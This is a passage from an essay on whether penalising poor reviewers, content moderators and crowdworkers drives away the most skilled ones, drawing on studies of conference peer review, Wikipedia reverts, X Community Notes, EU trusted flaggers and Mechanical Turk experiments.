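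Leaving is also harder when every conference has the same rules. ICCV, another computer-vision conference, adopted CVPR's penalties within the year, and CVPR planned to share its records of each reviewer's lateness and review quality with other conferences. The people who can still leave are those who don't need conference papers, such as a professor with a secure post or an engineer whose employer doesn't care about publications.

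An author who has to review but doesn't want to can stay and do the minimum. *Want Better ML Reviews?* calls universal compulsory reviewing a "slow-acting poison" for this reason, and suggests that people forced to review write rushed reviews from a template to protect their own papers. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), a study of invented references in conference papers, attributes a shift away from thorough reviewing to heavy workloads, unfamiliar topics and penalties for lateness. Neither measures the effect, which would also be hard to isolate because ACL Rolling Review relaxed its qualifications for reviewers when it introduced penalties.

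NeurIPS also noticed that some reviewers raised their scores just to end a long exchange with the authors, then kept quiet or criticised the paper in private discussion with the area chair. A penalty for missing or flimsy reviews wouldn't cover this.

ICLR says it will remove reviewers from its pool if area chairs have repeatedly flagged them for low-quality reviews. If the flags are accurate, this should raise the average quality of the remaining reviewers, but removal is closer to a reward than a penalty for someone who never wanted to review.

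### Who reviews best

Premise 1 is that skilled overseers have better outside options. In science, the people with the best alternatives tend to be senior. Their time is worth more, many of them have secure jobs, and a single review does little for their careers. If they also wrote the best reviews, a sanction that put them off reviewing would do real harm.

But senior people are often not the best reviewers. *What Makes a Good Reviewer and a Good Review for a General Medical Journal?* (Black et al., 1998) found that reviewers' characteristics explained only 8 per cent of the variation in review quality at the *BMJ*. Editors tended to rate younger reviewers more highly. Callaham and Tercier (2007) studied 306 experienced reviewers at an emergency-medicine journal and found that academic rank did not predict review quality. Reviewers who had finished their training within the past ten years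 did somewhat better than those who had finished earlier. At CVPR in 2025, according to Voxel51, PhD students wrote better reviews than established academics or people in industry.

A PhD student in machine learning usually needs conference papers to get a job, so students who review well are among the people least able to leave. For these conferences, premise 1 may be close to backwards. A harsh penalty could drive away senior researchers without making the average review worse.

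There are two reasons to be careful here. First, seniority is only a rough guide to outside options, and among people of the same age the most able may still have the most offers. Black and colleagues found that reviewers with training in epidemiology or statistics did better, and plenty of employers will pay for that training. Second, the ratings may reward long, conscientious reports, which students have more time to write. A senior reviewer may score badly for a two-sentence report pointing out that somebody proved the same result ten years ago, even if it saves the journal from a mistake.

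### Smaller penalties, and credit for good reviews

In *Want Better ML Reviews?*, Shaochen Zhong of Rice University argues that rejecting reviewers' own papers is too blunt a penalty, so harsh that organisers can use it only where the evidence is beyond dispute, mostly against reviewers who submitted nothing. Common faults, such as asking every author for "more experiments" or refusing to reconsider a clear misunderstanding, go unpunished. Zhong compares rejection to a felony charge and says reviewing also needs an equivalent of minor offences.

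The proposed remedy is a points system that several conferences would share. A standard review might earn one point, an emergency review two, and an award for outstanding reviewing another three. Reviewers could use five points to skip an assigned duty, authors could use 50 to get an extra expert reviewer, and 100 would cover registration at a conference. Zhong offers all these numbers only as illustrations. Reviewers could lose points for poor work if almost all of the paper's other reviewers agreed that it was poor and the area chair confirmed it, and they could appeal. A mistaken deduction would harm a reviewer far less than a rejected paper.

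Like IMPACT in Washington's schools, such a scheme would make the job more attractive to people who do it well and less attractive to those who do it badly, so it should improve selection. But one of the rewards, being able to skip an assignment, might work against this. Suppose two people each complete four reviews. One wins the award and ends up with seven points, while the other loses two points for poor work and ends up with two. Only the better reviewer has enough points to skip the next assignment.

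In response to a related worry, that conferences would lose reviewers to exemptions, Zhong doubts that people willing to spend many points to opt out would do good work if they had to review. That may be true of someone with no time to spare that month. The points spent on opting out could also go to people who have time, including researchers with no paper under review, who currently have little reason to help.

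*Paying for Publication with Peer Review* (2026) describes a similar system in more detail, designed for a new journal. A top rating adds 3 points to a reviewer's reputation, and a poor one subtracts 5. If an editor flags a report as low quality, the reviewer loses 20 points and the credit for that report. A reviewer would need seven top ratings to recover from one flag. Reviewers with low reputations receive fewer invitations.

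All such systems depend on who gives the ratings. In the 1999 *BMJ* trial, authors rated the reviews of their papers before they knew the journal's decision. On average, they gave 3.20 to reviews that recommended publication and 2.65 to reviews that recommended rejection, while editors scored the two kinds almost equally. If journals based penalties on authors' ratings, the reviewers who found the most faults would be penalized most. Those reviewers could protect themselves by being kinder, and the ones who cared most about standards would have the most reason to stop reviewing.

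*The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards* (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2025) suggests a way round this. Authors would first see only the reviewer's summary, the paper's strengths and some questions, and would rate the reviewer on those before seeing the weaknesses and the score. This should prevent revenge ratings and expose reviewers who haven't read the paper. But because the ratings wouldn't cover the criticism, they would reveal little about how good a reviewer is at finding faults.

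Zhong gives no experimental results and argues that conferences can't rerun history under different rules. But they could assign reviewers to different rules at random, as the journals did. A conference with 20,000 reviewers could give half of them a points penalty for poor work, then use area chairs' earlier ratings to compare which reviewers in each half came back the following year. That would test premises 3 and 4 far better than anything the conferences have published.

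## Content moderation: accuracy targets, reversals and lost privileges

Content moderators judge whether posts, videos and comments break a platform's rules or mislead people. Many do it for a living, often at outsourcing companies that can dock their pay or dismiss them. Volunteers do similar work on Wikipedia and X, where the usual penalty is having their work undone or losing a privilege. Like journal reviewers, these volunteers can leave without losing income.

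### How companies score paid moderators

A moderation company typically measures quality by having a second person re-judge a sample of each moderator's decisions. If that person disagrees with four out of 50 decisions, the moderator scores 92 per cent. The company sets a target, and a moderator who keeps missing it may lose a bonus and eventually the job.

Companies rarely publish their accuracy targets. The outsourcing company Conectys advertises 94.69 per cent accuracy against a target of 91.97 per cent, so checkers faulted about 5 decisions in 100 and the target allowed 8. These figures cover a whole operation, so they don't show how many moderators missed the target or what happened to them.

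The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) reports that the pay of nearly all moderators depends on meeting performance targets, with bonuses worth up to a quarter of their total salary. Its reporter spoke to several moderators who had lost their jobs for missing targets. Many moderators thought the targets were attainable, while others thought nobody could keep meeting them.

Companies often set targets for speed as well as accuracy. A moderator who stops to look up an unfamiliar slogan may decide correctly and still be penalized for slowness. Someone who guesses could be faster and, if most posts are easy, almost as accurate.

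The accuracy score also measures agreement with the checker, who may be wrong. New York University's Stern business school reported in 2020 that moderators' disputes with quality-control reviewers took up time and helped create a "rancorous atmosphere". The same report criticised Facebook for expanding into countries without enough moderators who understood the local languages and cultures. A moderator might remove a post because she recognises an innocent-looking phrase as a local threat, and a checker who doesn't know the phrase might mark the removal as an error. If this happens often, it supports premise 2, because the score penalises skilled moderators for being right.

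### Why paid moderators leave

Turnover figures are also scarce, and the ones that companies publish are advertisements. iQor, another outsourcing company, claims voluntary attrition of 2 per cent in a team of more than 200. That figure excludes dismissals, so it leaves out any moderator fired for missing a target. A low figure may only mean that staff can't find better jobs.

Moderators have strong reasons to leave that are unrelated to accuracy targets. NYU Stern describes people left emotionally debilitated by the material, often without proper counselling. The Bureau argues that the companies could afford to pay more and choose not to. *Wellbeing in Crisis*, Heyworth's student report on Meta's moderators in Africa, cites another of the Bureau's 2025 investigations, whose headline mentions suicide attempts and sackings. Some recent departures were involuntary, because companies have been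 replacing moderators with AI, as Bloomberg's *AI Is Replacing Online Moderators, But It's Bad at the Job* (2025) reports.

Low pay and fear of sanctions are especially hard to tell apart as reasons for leaving, because either could first drive away the moderators who can earn more elsewhere. An employer whose best moderators left therefore couldn't conclude that the accuracy target was responsible. Distress is easier to distinguish because it could drive out good and bad moderators alike.

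These causes can combine. One moderator in Honduras told the Bureau that the company had ended the job during a severe mental health crisis. If disturbing material makes people slower and less accurate, a target penalizes moderators the work has harmed, including some who used to be excellent.

Moderation companies are unusually well placed to find out whether their accuracy targets drive away the best moderators, because they already have accuracy scores for everyone who leaves. They could run a randomised trial, as conferences could with reviewers, by removing the threat of dismissal for half their teams and comparing the earlier scores of the moderators who left each half. None of these accounts even compares the scores of moderators who left with those of moderators who stayed.

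### Undone edits on Wikipedia

On Wikipedia, anyone can undo, or "revert", another editor's change. Reverts are a very mild penalty, and they affect editors rather than moderators, although many edits correct other people's mistakes. Reverts still help test premise 3, because editors can easily leave.

The difficulty is that vandals get reverted and also tend not to stay. In *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2012) therefore had people rate newcomers' first edits. They sampled 100 newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011 and hid the dates from the raters. They then focused on "desirable" newcomers, those who were at least trying to help.

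Between the first half of 2006 and the first half of 2007, the share of desirable newcomers who had an edit reverted in their first session rose from 6.1 to 18.2 per cent. Over the same period, the share who were still editing at least two months later fell from 25.6 to 11.7 per cent. The proportion of newcomers who were desirable stayed fairly steady from 2006, so a decline in their quality doesn't explain these changes.

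Halfaker and colleagues also found that desirable newcomers whose edits were reverted were less likely to stay than other desirable newcomers, after allowing for when they joined and how much they edited in their first session. The estimates imply that someone with a 25.6 per cent chance of staying would have a chance of about 17 per cent after a revert, or about 13 per cent if another editor deleted the article they had worked on. Reverts made with semi-automatic tools seemed to make newcomers even less likely to stay than manual ones did, but that estimate is very imprecise.

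The researchers conclude that rejection substantially affected Wikipedia's decline. But the rise in reverts can't directly account for much of the fall in retention. About 12 more newcomers in every 100 had an edit reverted. Even if all of them had left as a result, retention would have fallen by only about 3 percentage points, compared with an actual fall of nearly 14. Based on the estimated effect of a revert, it would have fallen by about 1 point. Deleted articles, automated warnings and a growing rulebook may have put off many more people, including some whose own edits survived.

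Other research also suggests that retention has many causes. *Investigating Deletion in Wikipedia* (2013) cites a finding that newcomers who began by creating an article were more than six times as likely to leave immediately if the article was deleted. Some of them, such as people who came only to advertise a business, would have left anyway. *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* (2022) studied 17 Wikipedia language editions that held back some edits until an experienced editor approved them. This made newcomers only very slightly less likely to return.

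Help for newcomers hasn't made much difference either. *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (2026) describes an experiment that tested a special homepage with suggested tasks. It involved 244,060 people across 27 Wikipedia communities. Newcomers who got the homepage were slightly more likely to make a first edit, but no more likely to stay.

The way editors delivered the sanction may have mattered too. When newcomers tried to discuss a revert, editors who had reverted by hand replied 56 per cent of the time in 2010. Editors using Huggle, a program for judging edits as fast as possible, replied on average 7 per cent of the time. Most rejections of well-meaning newcomers seemed to come from misunderstandings of Wikipedia's customs, which a short explanation might have corrected.

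The study supports premise 3 for beginners, since well-meaning newcomers seemed to leave over a sanction that only wasted some of their work. It doesn't show that the skilled ones left first. The raters tried to separate newcomers who made valuable edits from those who meant well but weren't productive, but they disagreed too often, so the researchers treated the two as one group. Experienced editors may also react differently, and *When expertise gone missing* (2021) notes that there has been little research on keeping prolific editors.

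*How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior* (2014) also bears on premise 4, which weighs lost skill against extra care. It found that people whose posts received negative ratings wrote worse posts afterwards, while those who received positive ratings did not significantly improve. If overseers reacted the same way, a sanction would reduce the quality of their work even if nobody left.

### Losing the right to write Community Notes

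X's Community Notes programme is closer to oversight. Volunteers write short notes correcting or explaining misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. An algorithm publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful.

Since September 2022, new contributors have had to earn the right to write notes. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains that contributors gain points when their ratings match the label the algorithm eventually gives a note and lose points when they don't. Contributors lose the right to write notes if at least three of their five most recent notes end up labelled "Not Helpful".

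Most notes that fail to be rated helpful don't count against their writers. Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford (2025), in *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X*, found that the algorithm rated about 9 per cent of notes "Helpful" and about 3.5 per cent "Not Helpful", and left 87 per cent waiting for more ratings. If each of a writer's notes had an independent 3.5 per cent chance of being rated "Not Helpful", three or more of any five would receive that label about once in 2,500 times. With a 20 per cent chance per note, this would happen about 6 per cent of the time. A good writer should therefore rarely lose the right to write notes through bad luck alone, which counts against premise 2.

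This is reassuring only if the label reflects quality. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) found that the algorithm is highly sensitive to raters' biases, such as a tendency to mark down notes that conflict with their politics. Some people also try to rig the ratings. Columbia Journalism Review describes a Telegram channel that asked its subscribers to rate a note on one of its posts as unhelpful. A writer who often corrects accounts with organised followers could lose the right to write notes because the corrections are accurate.

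*The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) found that volunteers propose notes on hard-to-check claims as often as on easy ones, but the notes on hard claims receive fewer ratings and are less likely to be published. A note without enough ratings doesn't threaten the writer's privileges, but writers who want their notes published have a reason to choose easier claims.

According to BGR's *Twitter's Community Notes Feature Is Getting More Restrictive*, Community Notes announced in December 2022 that its entry requirement had raised average note quality so much that it would apply the requirement to existing contributors as well. This fits the rival view that stricter rules keep out weaker contributors. However, the requirement is an entrance test as well as a penalty, and rating other people's notes may also teach newcomers to write better ones.

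### Agreeing with the majority

A contributor who fears losing points can also stay and change how they rate. Alimohammadi and colleagues compared ratings from before and after October 2022. The algorithm places each rater on a scale according to whose notes they tend to like, and the researchers called the less common side the minority. The minority's share of raters fell from 41.6 to 36.2 per cent, and its remaining members moved closer to the centre.

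Raters who had joined before the rules changed shifted more than those who joined in the following three months, which suggests that experienced raters adapted, though new members could also have caused some of the shift. Minority raters also moved away from controversial notes. In the 12 weeks after the rules changed, the share of their ratings that went to such notes fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters.

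This resembles the surgeons who stayed in practice but avoided the sickest patients. Raters with minority views aren't necessarily more skilled, but those who know something most people don't are under the same pressure to keep quiet. They could keep a perfect record by giving the answer they expect everyone else to give.

It's hard to blame the rules alone because the programme was changing in other ways around that time. Elon Musk bought Twitter (now X) in October 2022, and the company quickly opened the programme to more people and, at about the same time, relaxed its definition of a helpful note. Alimohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison of controversial and uncontroversial topics doesn't identify the cause.

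They propose giving more weight to raters whose judgements are consistent, after allowing for each rater's usual viewpoint, whether or not those judgements match the majority's. In a test on past data, this reduced the average error in predicting the following week's ratings by about 6 per cent. The change would remove the direct reward for conforming, but consistency isn't a measure of skill either, because a person can be consistently wrong.

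### Which note writers stop

Most note writers stop within a year, and the share who do has grown. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues found that 40 per cent of those who wrote their first note in the second half of 2023 were still contributing a year later, compared with 31 per cent of those who started in the second half of 2024.

One possible reason is that most of their notes are never published. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* reports that writers whose notes are never published are less likely to continue. Those writers may be less committed, though, so Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues compared people whose first note scored just above the publication threshold with those who scored just below it. Publication seemed to raise the chance of writing a second note by 9.6 percentage points, from about 69 per cent, but the true effect could be anywhere from a fall of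 3 points to a rise of 23.5. Having a note go unpublished is also milder than losing the right to write notes, so this comparison doesn't show how people react to losing that right.

Competition from AI could also be driving human writers away. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues say that a handful of AI writers now produce most of the helpful notes. According to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), most of those notes are on posts for which no human had proposed one. The AI writers are therefore largely filling gaps, but volunteers may still feel less needed.

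It matters a great deal which writers stop, because the top 1 per cent have produced 36 per cent of all helpful notes since 2024. In a group of 1,000 writers with that distribution, losing five of the top ten would typically remove about 18 per cent of the helpful notes. About 280 of the other 990 would have to leave to cause the same loss. A sanction could therefore satisfy premise 4 by driving away very few writers, which would hardly change the total number.

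### Suspending trusted flaggers

The EU's Digital Services Act gives special status to organisations that are expert at finding illegal content, such as child-protection hotlines and anti-piracy groups. Platforms must prioritise notices from these "trusted flaggers" but still decide what to remove. There were 90 trusted flaggers in 22 countries by 6 November, according to *EU Border Agency Frontex Tests the Limits of Europe's Trusted Flagger Rules* (Jahangir, 2026).

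Under the Act (reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*), a platform must tell the national regulator if a trusted flagger has sent many imprecise, inaccurate or poorly supported notices. The regulator can then suspend the flagger or revoke its status. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on trusted flaggers* (2026) are meant to help regulators apply these powers. There don't seem to be any well-known suspensions so far, so their effect on other flaggers is unknown.

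Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin (2026), in *There is literally zero funding*, interviewed representatives of seven trusted flaggers. They complained about extra work without extra money, and about platforms that limit how many links they can report at once. One organisation had spent more than 200 hours on its application. One interviewee felt exposed because platforms try to discredit flaggers' evidence in court, but none said they worried about suspension. All seven organisations had chosen to apply, though, so the interviews couldn't show whether the risk of suspension had put others off.

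The interviews suggest that flaggers who report content that is harder to judge would be most at risk. A representative of one organisation said that its reports had a very high success rate because copyright violations are more clear-cut than political content. If regulators suspended flaggers whose error rate exceeded a fixed limit, a competent group that reports hate speech might lose its status before a mediocre anti-piracy firm did. Platforms also supply the evidence that a flagger is inaccurate, and one interviewee believed that they make reporting difficult because removing content costs them revenue.

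Trusted flaggers have already suffered for their work in ways unrelated to the accuracy of their notices. Heise's *Digital Services Act* reports that the first German trusted flagger faced hatred and defamation, and that the US government imposed sanctions on two activists from another trusted flagger, HateAid. Being more careful would not have prevented either, so if these organisations gave up flagging, it would be a mistake to blame the Act's accuracy rules.

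### Testing the premises with moderators' records

None of these studies measures the skill of the people who left because of a sanction. They also don't show whether better moderators have better outside options, so premise 1 remains untested. A volunteer's outside option is mostly another use of free time, which is hard to value and may have little to do with skill.

Community Notes offers the best chance of testing premises 2 and 3 together, because X publishes the notes, the ratings and the code. Researchers could take writers with two "Not Helpful" notes among their latest five and compare those whose next note became the third with those whose next note narrowly avoided that label. Because the first group can't write for a while, researchers would need to track whether its members keep rating other people's notes and later return to writing. They could judge how good each writer had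 been from earlier notes. Finding that the best writers were the least likely to come back would be direct evidence of adverse selection.

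## Crowdsourced work: refused pay, bad ratings and bans

Economists have tested the premises more directly on crowdsourcing platforms, where companies and researchers post small jobs for anyone to do online. The economists can measure how accurately people work, offer them different terms and see who accepts. Most of these jobs involve producing something, such as typed text, rather than judging other people's work, but people on these platforms also moderate content and label data for AI systems. The usual penalty is harsh, because the customer can refuse to pay and still keep the work.

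The best-studied platform is Amazon Mechanical Turk. Kauffman (2026) writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that it once had more than 500,000 workers signed up, many of whom relied on it as a full-time job. Amazon closed it on 30 September 2026.

### Rejections and the approval rate

A customer, called a requester, posted a batch of tasks with a price for each. Workers chose a task and submitted the result, which the requester approved or rejected. Benson, Sojourner and Umyarov (2018) explain in *Can Reputation Discipline the Gig Economy?* that requesters could reject work for any reason or none, and workers could not appeal.

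Each rejection also lowered the worker's approval rate, the share of their submitted tasks that requesters had approved. Requesters used this rate to decide who could do their jobs. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (Huang, Fleisig and Klein, 2023) notes that some research recommends a minimum of 99 per cent. At that threshold, a second rejection shuts out a newcomer who has done 100 tasks, while someone who has done 10,000 can have 100 rejections and still qualify.

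Requesters could also block individual workers, which put those workers at risk of removal from the whole platform. One worker quoted in *Taking a HIT*, by McInnis, Cosley and colleagues, was blocked by a requester without ever having knowingly worked for them, and pointed out that requesters could use many names. On Prolific, a rival platform that is still open, workers face a similar sanction. According to *Asymmetric Information in Wage Contracts*, they earn nothing for rejected work and their approval rating falls.

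A worker's approval rate depended on whom they worked for. Benson and colleagues had an assistant do hundreds of tasks diligently, without knowing how other workers had rated the requesters. Requesters with good ratings on Turkopticon, a website where workers reviewed them, rejected 3 of the assistant's 223 submissions, those with no ratings rejected 7 of 164, and those with bad ratings rejected 15 of 211. The same careful worker could therefore expect an approval rate of nearly 99 per cent working only for well-rated requesters, and about 93 per cent working only for badly rated ones.

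This gives some support to premise 2, since a sanction that depends so much on the requester can't depend only on the worker's skill. But Vinogradov and Shadrina's model turns on how often careful people are penalized compared with careless ones. The audit had no careless assistant, so it can't show how much more often requesters reject bad work than good work.

### How workers avoid unfair requesters

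A group of 391 American workers wrote 1,092 comments about the platform's terms, and McInnis and colleagues analysed the 437 about rejection. Workers generally accepted that requesters should reject careless or dishonest work. They objected when the task itself was at fault, when nobody had told them the criteria, or when the requester gave no reason. One worker lost a payment for skipping a translation section that the survey did not contain.

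Many workers avoided requesters with bad reviews. They also tended to avoid those with no reviews, who might be too inexperienced to judge work fairly or might be dishonest requesters starting again under a new name. They preferred short, concrete tasks with obvious criteria to long or vague ones. The researchers had no record of how accurate these workers were, but if the best workers were the most cautious, requesters who needed careful judgement would have had the most trouble attracting them.

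Other workers took the task but aimed only to avoid rejection. One used a character counter to write 50 characters more than the minimum. Another said that workers spent hours researching how to avoid unfair rejections, when they could have been doing good work for honest requesters.

Huang and colleagues surveyed about 150 workers. Of these, 36 per cent said that a requester's approval rate affected whether they started a task, and 40 per cent said that it affected how much effort they made, though the survey doesn't show whether they worked harder or less hard for strict requesters. The survey admitted only workers with approval rates of at least 97 per cent, so it missed anyone whom rejections had already shut out of better jobs.

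About 22 per cent of these workers said a requester had unfairly rejected their work because they finished too fast. A minimum time can catch people who click at random, but it also penalizes those who are quick because they are good at the task. It may not make people more careful, since 42 per cent of workers said they did other things until the minimum time was up.

Avoiding one requester was much easier than leaving the platform. In the same survey, 70 per cent of workers said they earned more on Mechanical Turk than they could elsewhere, and another 22 per cent said they earned about the same. Kauffman, who needed to work from home because of an illness, describes having "no meaningful choice" about accepting low pay. For such people, the main alternative to one requester's task was usually another requester's task. Workers with high approval rates had more tasks to choose from, so premise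 1 could be true within the platform even if few workers had good prospects outside it.

### An experiment with 36 invented employers

Benson and colleagues created 36 requester accounts to measure how strongly workers avoid badly rated requesters. Using text copied from real Turkopticon reviews, they posted eight to twelve good reviews for each of 12 accounts, eight to twelve bad ones for each of another 12, and none for the other 12.

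For three days, the accounts took turns posting the same task for an hour at a time. Each kind of account had one turn at every hour of the day. The task, which paid 20 cents, was to find the alcoholic drinks on a picture of a grocery receipt and type in their names, quantities and prices.

In their summary, Benson and colleagues say that well-rated accounts recruited workers about 50 per cent faster than unrated ones and 100 per cent faster than badly rated ones. The first gap is a little smaller in the detailed figures. Over the three days, well-rated accounts received 2.05 times as many completed tasks as badly rated ones and 1.37 times as many as unrated ones. On the last afternoon, a worker noticed the pattern and exposed the fake reviews on Reddit. Without the final 12 hours, and after adjusting for the day and hour, recruitment was 84 per cent faster for well-rated accounts than for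 badly rated ones, and 36 per cent faster for unrated accounts than for badly rated ones.

These effects are large. The researchers calculate that an unrated account would have had to offer 37 cents, and a badly rated one 59 cents, to recruit workers as fast as a well-rated account offering 20 cents. They base this on an earlier estimate of how workers on the platform respond to pay.

But the quality of the work was about the same. Between 61 and 63 per cent of submissions were free of errors under each reputation, and between 3 and 5 per cent had major errors, such as listing no alcoholic drinks. None of these differences was statistically significant.

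It seems unlikely that the equal quality hides a selection effect, with the best workers avoiding the badly rated accounts and the others making up the difference by taking extra care for fear of rejection. Workers had to install Turkopticon themselves to see the ratings, and only 55 of 100 mentioned it in a survey. Most people who worked for the badly rated accounts therefore probably couldn't see the ratings and had no special reason to fear rejection. If the workers who checked ratings had been much more accurate than those who didn't, the well-rated accounts should have received noticeably better work.

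The experiment could still have missed a moderate difference in skill. The well-rated accounts received roughly 740 submissions and the badly rated ones 360, so chance could produce a gap of about six percentage points. Only about half of the work for the well-rated accounts came from the extra workers whom the good ratings attracted, so those workers could have been ten percentage points more accurate than everyone else without the experiment reliably detecting it.

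Having fewer workers can also reduce quality indirectly. Workers identified each drink correctly 89 per cent of the time. If two people check every item and a third settles any disagreement, accuracy rises to nearly 97 per cent, at a little over twice the cost. Benson and colleagues calculate that a well-rated requester could cut the pay per task enough to cover the extra checks and still finish sooner than an unrated one. An employer with a reputation for unfairness may therefore get equally good individual answers but have too few people to double-check them.

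The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of unfair rejection, because the bad reviews also gave the lowest scores for pay, promptness and communication. In the audit, the assistant earned about $2.83 an hour from well-rated requesters and just under $2 from badly rated ones. Rejections accounted for about a fifth of that gap, and the rest came from tasks that took longer. Workers may have avoided the badly rated accounts mainly because they expected to earn less.

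Benson and colleagues also studied seven Turkopticon outages, which lasted about ten hours on average. Workers stayed on the platform, and total work rose very slightly. But they did less for well-rated requesters who seldom posted tasks and more for well-rated requesters they probably already knew. Badly rated requesters saw little change, presumably because their workers hadn't been using the ratings. Unfair requesters can therefore make recruitment harder for fair ones, because workers who can't tell which requesters are fair stick to those they already know.

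### How fear of rejection affects care

Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, measured the effort effect on its own, which helps in judging premise 4. They asked 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers to proofread an article, which is a simple kind of oversight. The researchers had inserted 20 spelling mistakes, so they knew every right answer.

All workers saw the same offer of 50 cents before accepting the job. Afterwards, the researchers told a randomly chosen half that they would be paid as long as they found at least one mistake. Nobody knew about this guarantee when they took the job, so it couldn't affect who applied. Among workers with no bonus, those with the guarantee found 1.5 fewer mistakes on average.

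Workers without the guarantee probably took more care because they feared rejection. But workers may also have taken the guarantee as a sign that the requester didn't care much about quality. Ho and colleagues counted only the real mistakes that workers found, so fear of rejection could also have led to more false alarms without affecting the result.

Finding 1.5 more mistakes out of 20 raises the catch rate by 7.5 percentage points, which is a lot compared with the effect of most plausible losses of skill. In the earlier example, half the team is skilled, and skilled reviewers catch 90 per cent of faults while unskilled ones catch 70 per cent. If a threat raised both rates by 7.5 points, the team would catch more faults than before unless the skilled share fell to an eighth or less.

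A reward worked about as well as the threat. Other workers could earn an extra dollar by finding 75 per cent of the mistakes their colleagues found. Those offered this bonus without a guarantee of the basic payment found 1.3 more mistakes than workers on ordinary terms. With the bonus available, the guarantee no longer made a significant difference.

Workers today might react differently to either incentive, because they can give the article to an AI model and avoid rejection without being careful. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* cites a 2023 study which found that up to 46 per cent of Mechanical Turk workers were using AI models for their tasks.

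### The same pay worded as a bonus or a penalty

*Your Loss Is My Gain* (de Quidt, 2014) provides the cleanest test of whether penalties put off good workers. In the first stage, 1,450 Mechanical Turk workers copied 50 strings of distorted letters, numbers and symbols for a flat $3, which measured their accuracy before any penalty could affect it. They then received an email with the share of strings they had typed correctly.

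About a week after the first job, de Quidt offered the workers a similar one in which their pay depended on one randomly checked string. Some read that the basic pay was $0.50 and would rise by $3 if that string was right, while others read that it was $3.50 and would fall by $3 if the string was wrong. Someone who typed 60 per cent of strings correctly could expect $2.30 under either offer. Other groups received offers with different amounts, again worded both ways.

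About 42 per cent of workers accepted the offer when it was worded as a bonus. The penalty wording raised acceptance by around 10 percentage points, making workers 25 per cent more likely to accept, even though people who dislike losses should prefer the bonus wording. Workers who accepted penalties had been just as accurate in the first stage as those who accepted bonuses, so there was no sign that the penalty wording attracted better or worse workers.

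The workers with penalties then typed 3.6 percentage points more of the strings correctly, or about 0.2 standard deviations. Adjusting for their earlier accuracy didn't change this figure, which suggests they were trying harder.

The penalty offers were probably popular because their basic pay looked generous. In a follow-up survey, workers who had received them gave the pay a better rating, although it was really the same. They probably didn't want the penalty to make themselves work harder, because the extra effort raised their expected earnings by no more than 10 cents.

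The gain in effort may be smaller than this experiment suggests. In *Bonus versus penalty* (2017), de Quidt, Fallucchi and colleagues randomly assigned 853 Mechanical Turk workers to bonus or penalty wording for a task that involved turning words into code. The two groups' output was almost identical. When the researchers combined their results with those of earlier studies, penalty wording raised performance by only about 0.07 of a standard deviation. They assigned the wording after people had joined, so their experiment doesn't test the finding about who accepts.

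### Who took the second job

Under both wordings, workers who had done badly in the first stage were less likely to take the second job. This fits the rival view that error-prone people avoid jobs that penalize errors. But all the second-stage offers tied pay to accuracy, so the experiment can't show whether the same people would have returned for flat pay.

Higher guaranteed pay seems to have attracted weaker workers. When de Quidt raised the guaranteed part from $0.50 to $2, about 15 percentage points more people accepted. Accuracy rose by about two points, or about four after adjusting for past performance. The difference suggests that the extra money made people try harder but also brought in some who were less accurate to begin with. Weaker workers would probably also be the first to leave if an employer cut guaranteed pay.

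The evidence on premise 1 also goes against the argument. In the first stage, workers stated the lowest hourly wage they would accept on the platform, a rough measure of how good their alternatives were. Workers with higher minimums tended to be slightly less accurate, and there was weak evidence that penalty offers attracted more of these workers.

These results are a limited guide to what happens when an employer introduces a real sanction. Both wordings paid the same for the same work, so the penalty wording left nobody worse off, whereas a reviewer loses money if her employer starts deducting fines from her salary. At most $3 was at stake, for a job that took about 40 minutes. The workers knew how accurate they were, the check had an objectively right answer, and the requester had already paid them promptly once. A content moderator facing dismissal over a disputed judgement may have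 none of these advantages.

### Who chooses guaranteed pay

*Asymmetric Information in Wage Contracts*, a paper for the 2026 meeting of the American Economic Association, reports a field experiment with about 3,000 workers on Prolific. The workers had five minutes to type up handwritten text. Most could choose between a piece rate of 3 cents per correctly typed sentence and a fixed payment, which varied at random from $1.20 to $21 an hour. Everybody also received a dollar for taking part.

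People paid a high wage may work harder because of it, which would make them look more able than they are. To account for this, the experimenter gave some people who had accepted a lower fixed payment a surprise raise to the top rate just before they began. The experimenter could then compare people who earned the same but had been willing to work for different amounts.

Slower typists were more willing to accept a low guaranteed wage. Among people who ended up on $21 an hour, those who had accepted $3 or less typed sentences worth $5.65 an hour at the piece rate, compared with $7.47 for those who had accepted offers of $10.80 or more. The lower the guaranteed wage, the more the fast typists preferred the piece rate, which is what we would expect if the argument about skilled overseers is right. Guaranteed pay also reduced effort, lowering output by about 6 per cent.

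An employer couldn't easily have screened out the slow typists, because differences in age, gender, employment and experience on the platform didn't explain the pattern. However, the main measure of output included sentences with errors, which made up nearly a fifth of the total, so it reflects speed more than care. Speed may be a poor guide to who would make a good overseer.

Workers' alternatives probably explain why this result differs from the finding that higher guaranteed pay attracted weaker workers. On Prolific, people who refused the guarantee got a piece rate for the same typing, which was worth most to the fastest typists. In de Quidt's experiment, people who refused the offer had to spend the time on something else, and skill at copying garbled text isn't worth much elsewhere. The Prolific experiment therefore made Premise 1 true by design, but the premise seems to have been false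 for the Mechanical Turk workers.

### Arbitrary penalties and predictable ones

Workers seem to tolerate penalties with clear rules but avoid those they can't predict or control. How often the penalties occur doesn't explain the difference. Badly rated requesters rejected about 7 per cent of the careful assistant's work. In de Quidt's experiment, the average worker had about a 40 per cent chance of failing the check, but the penalty wording still attracted people. Those workers knew the rule, their own accuracy and the most they could lose. Someone working for an unfamiliar requester knew none of these and also risked their approval rate.

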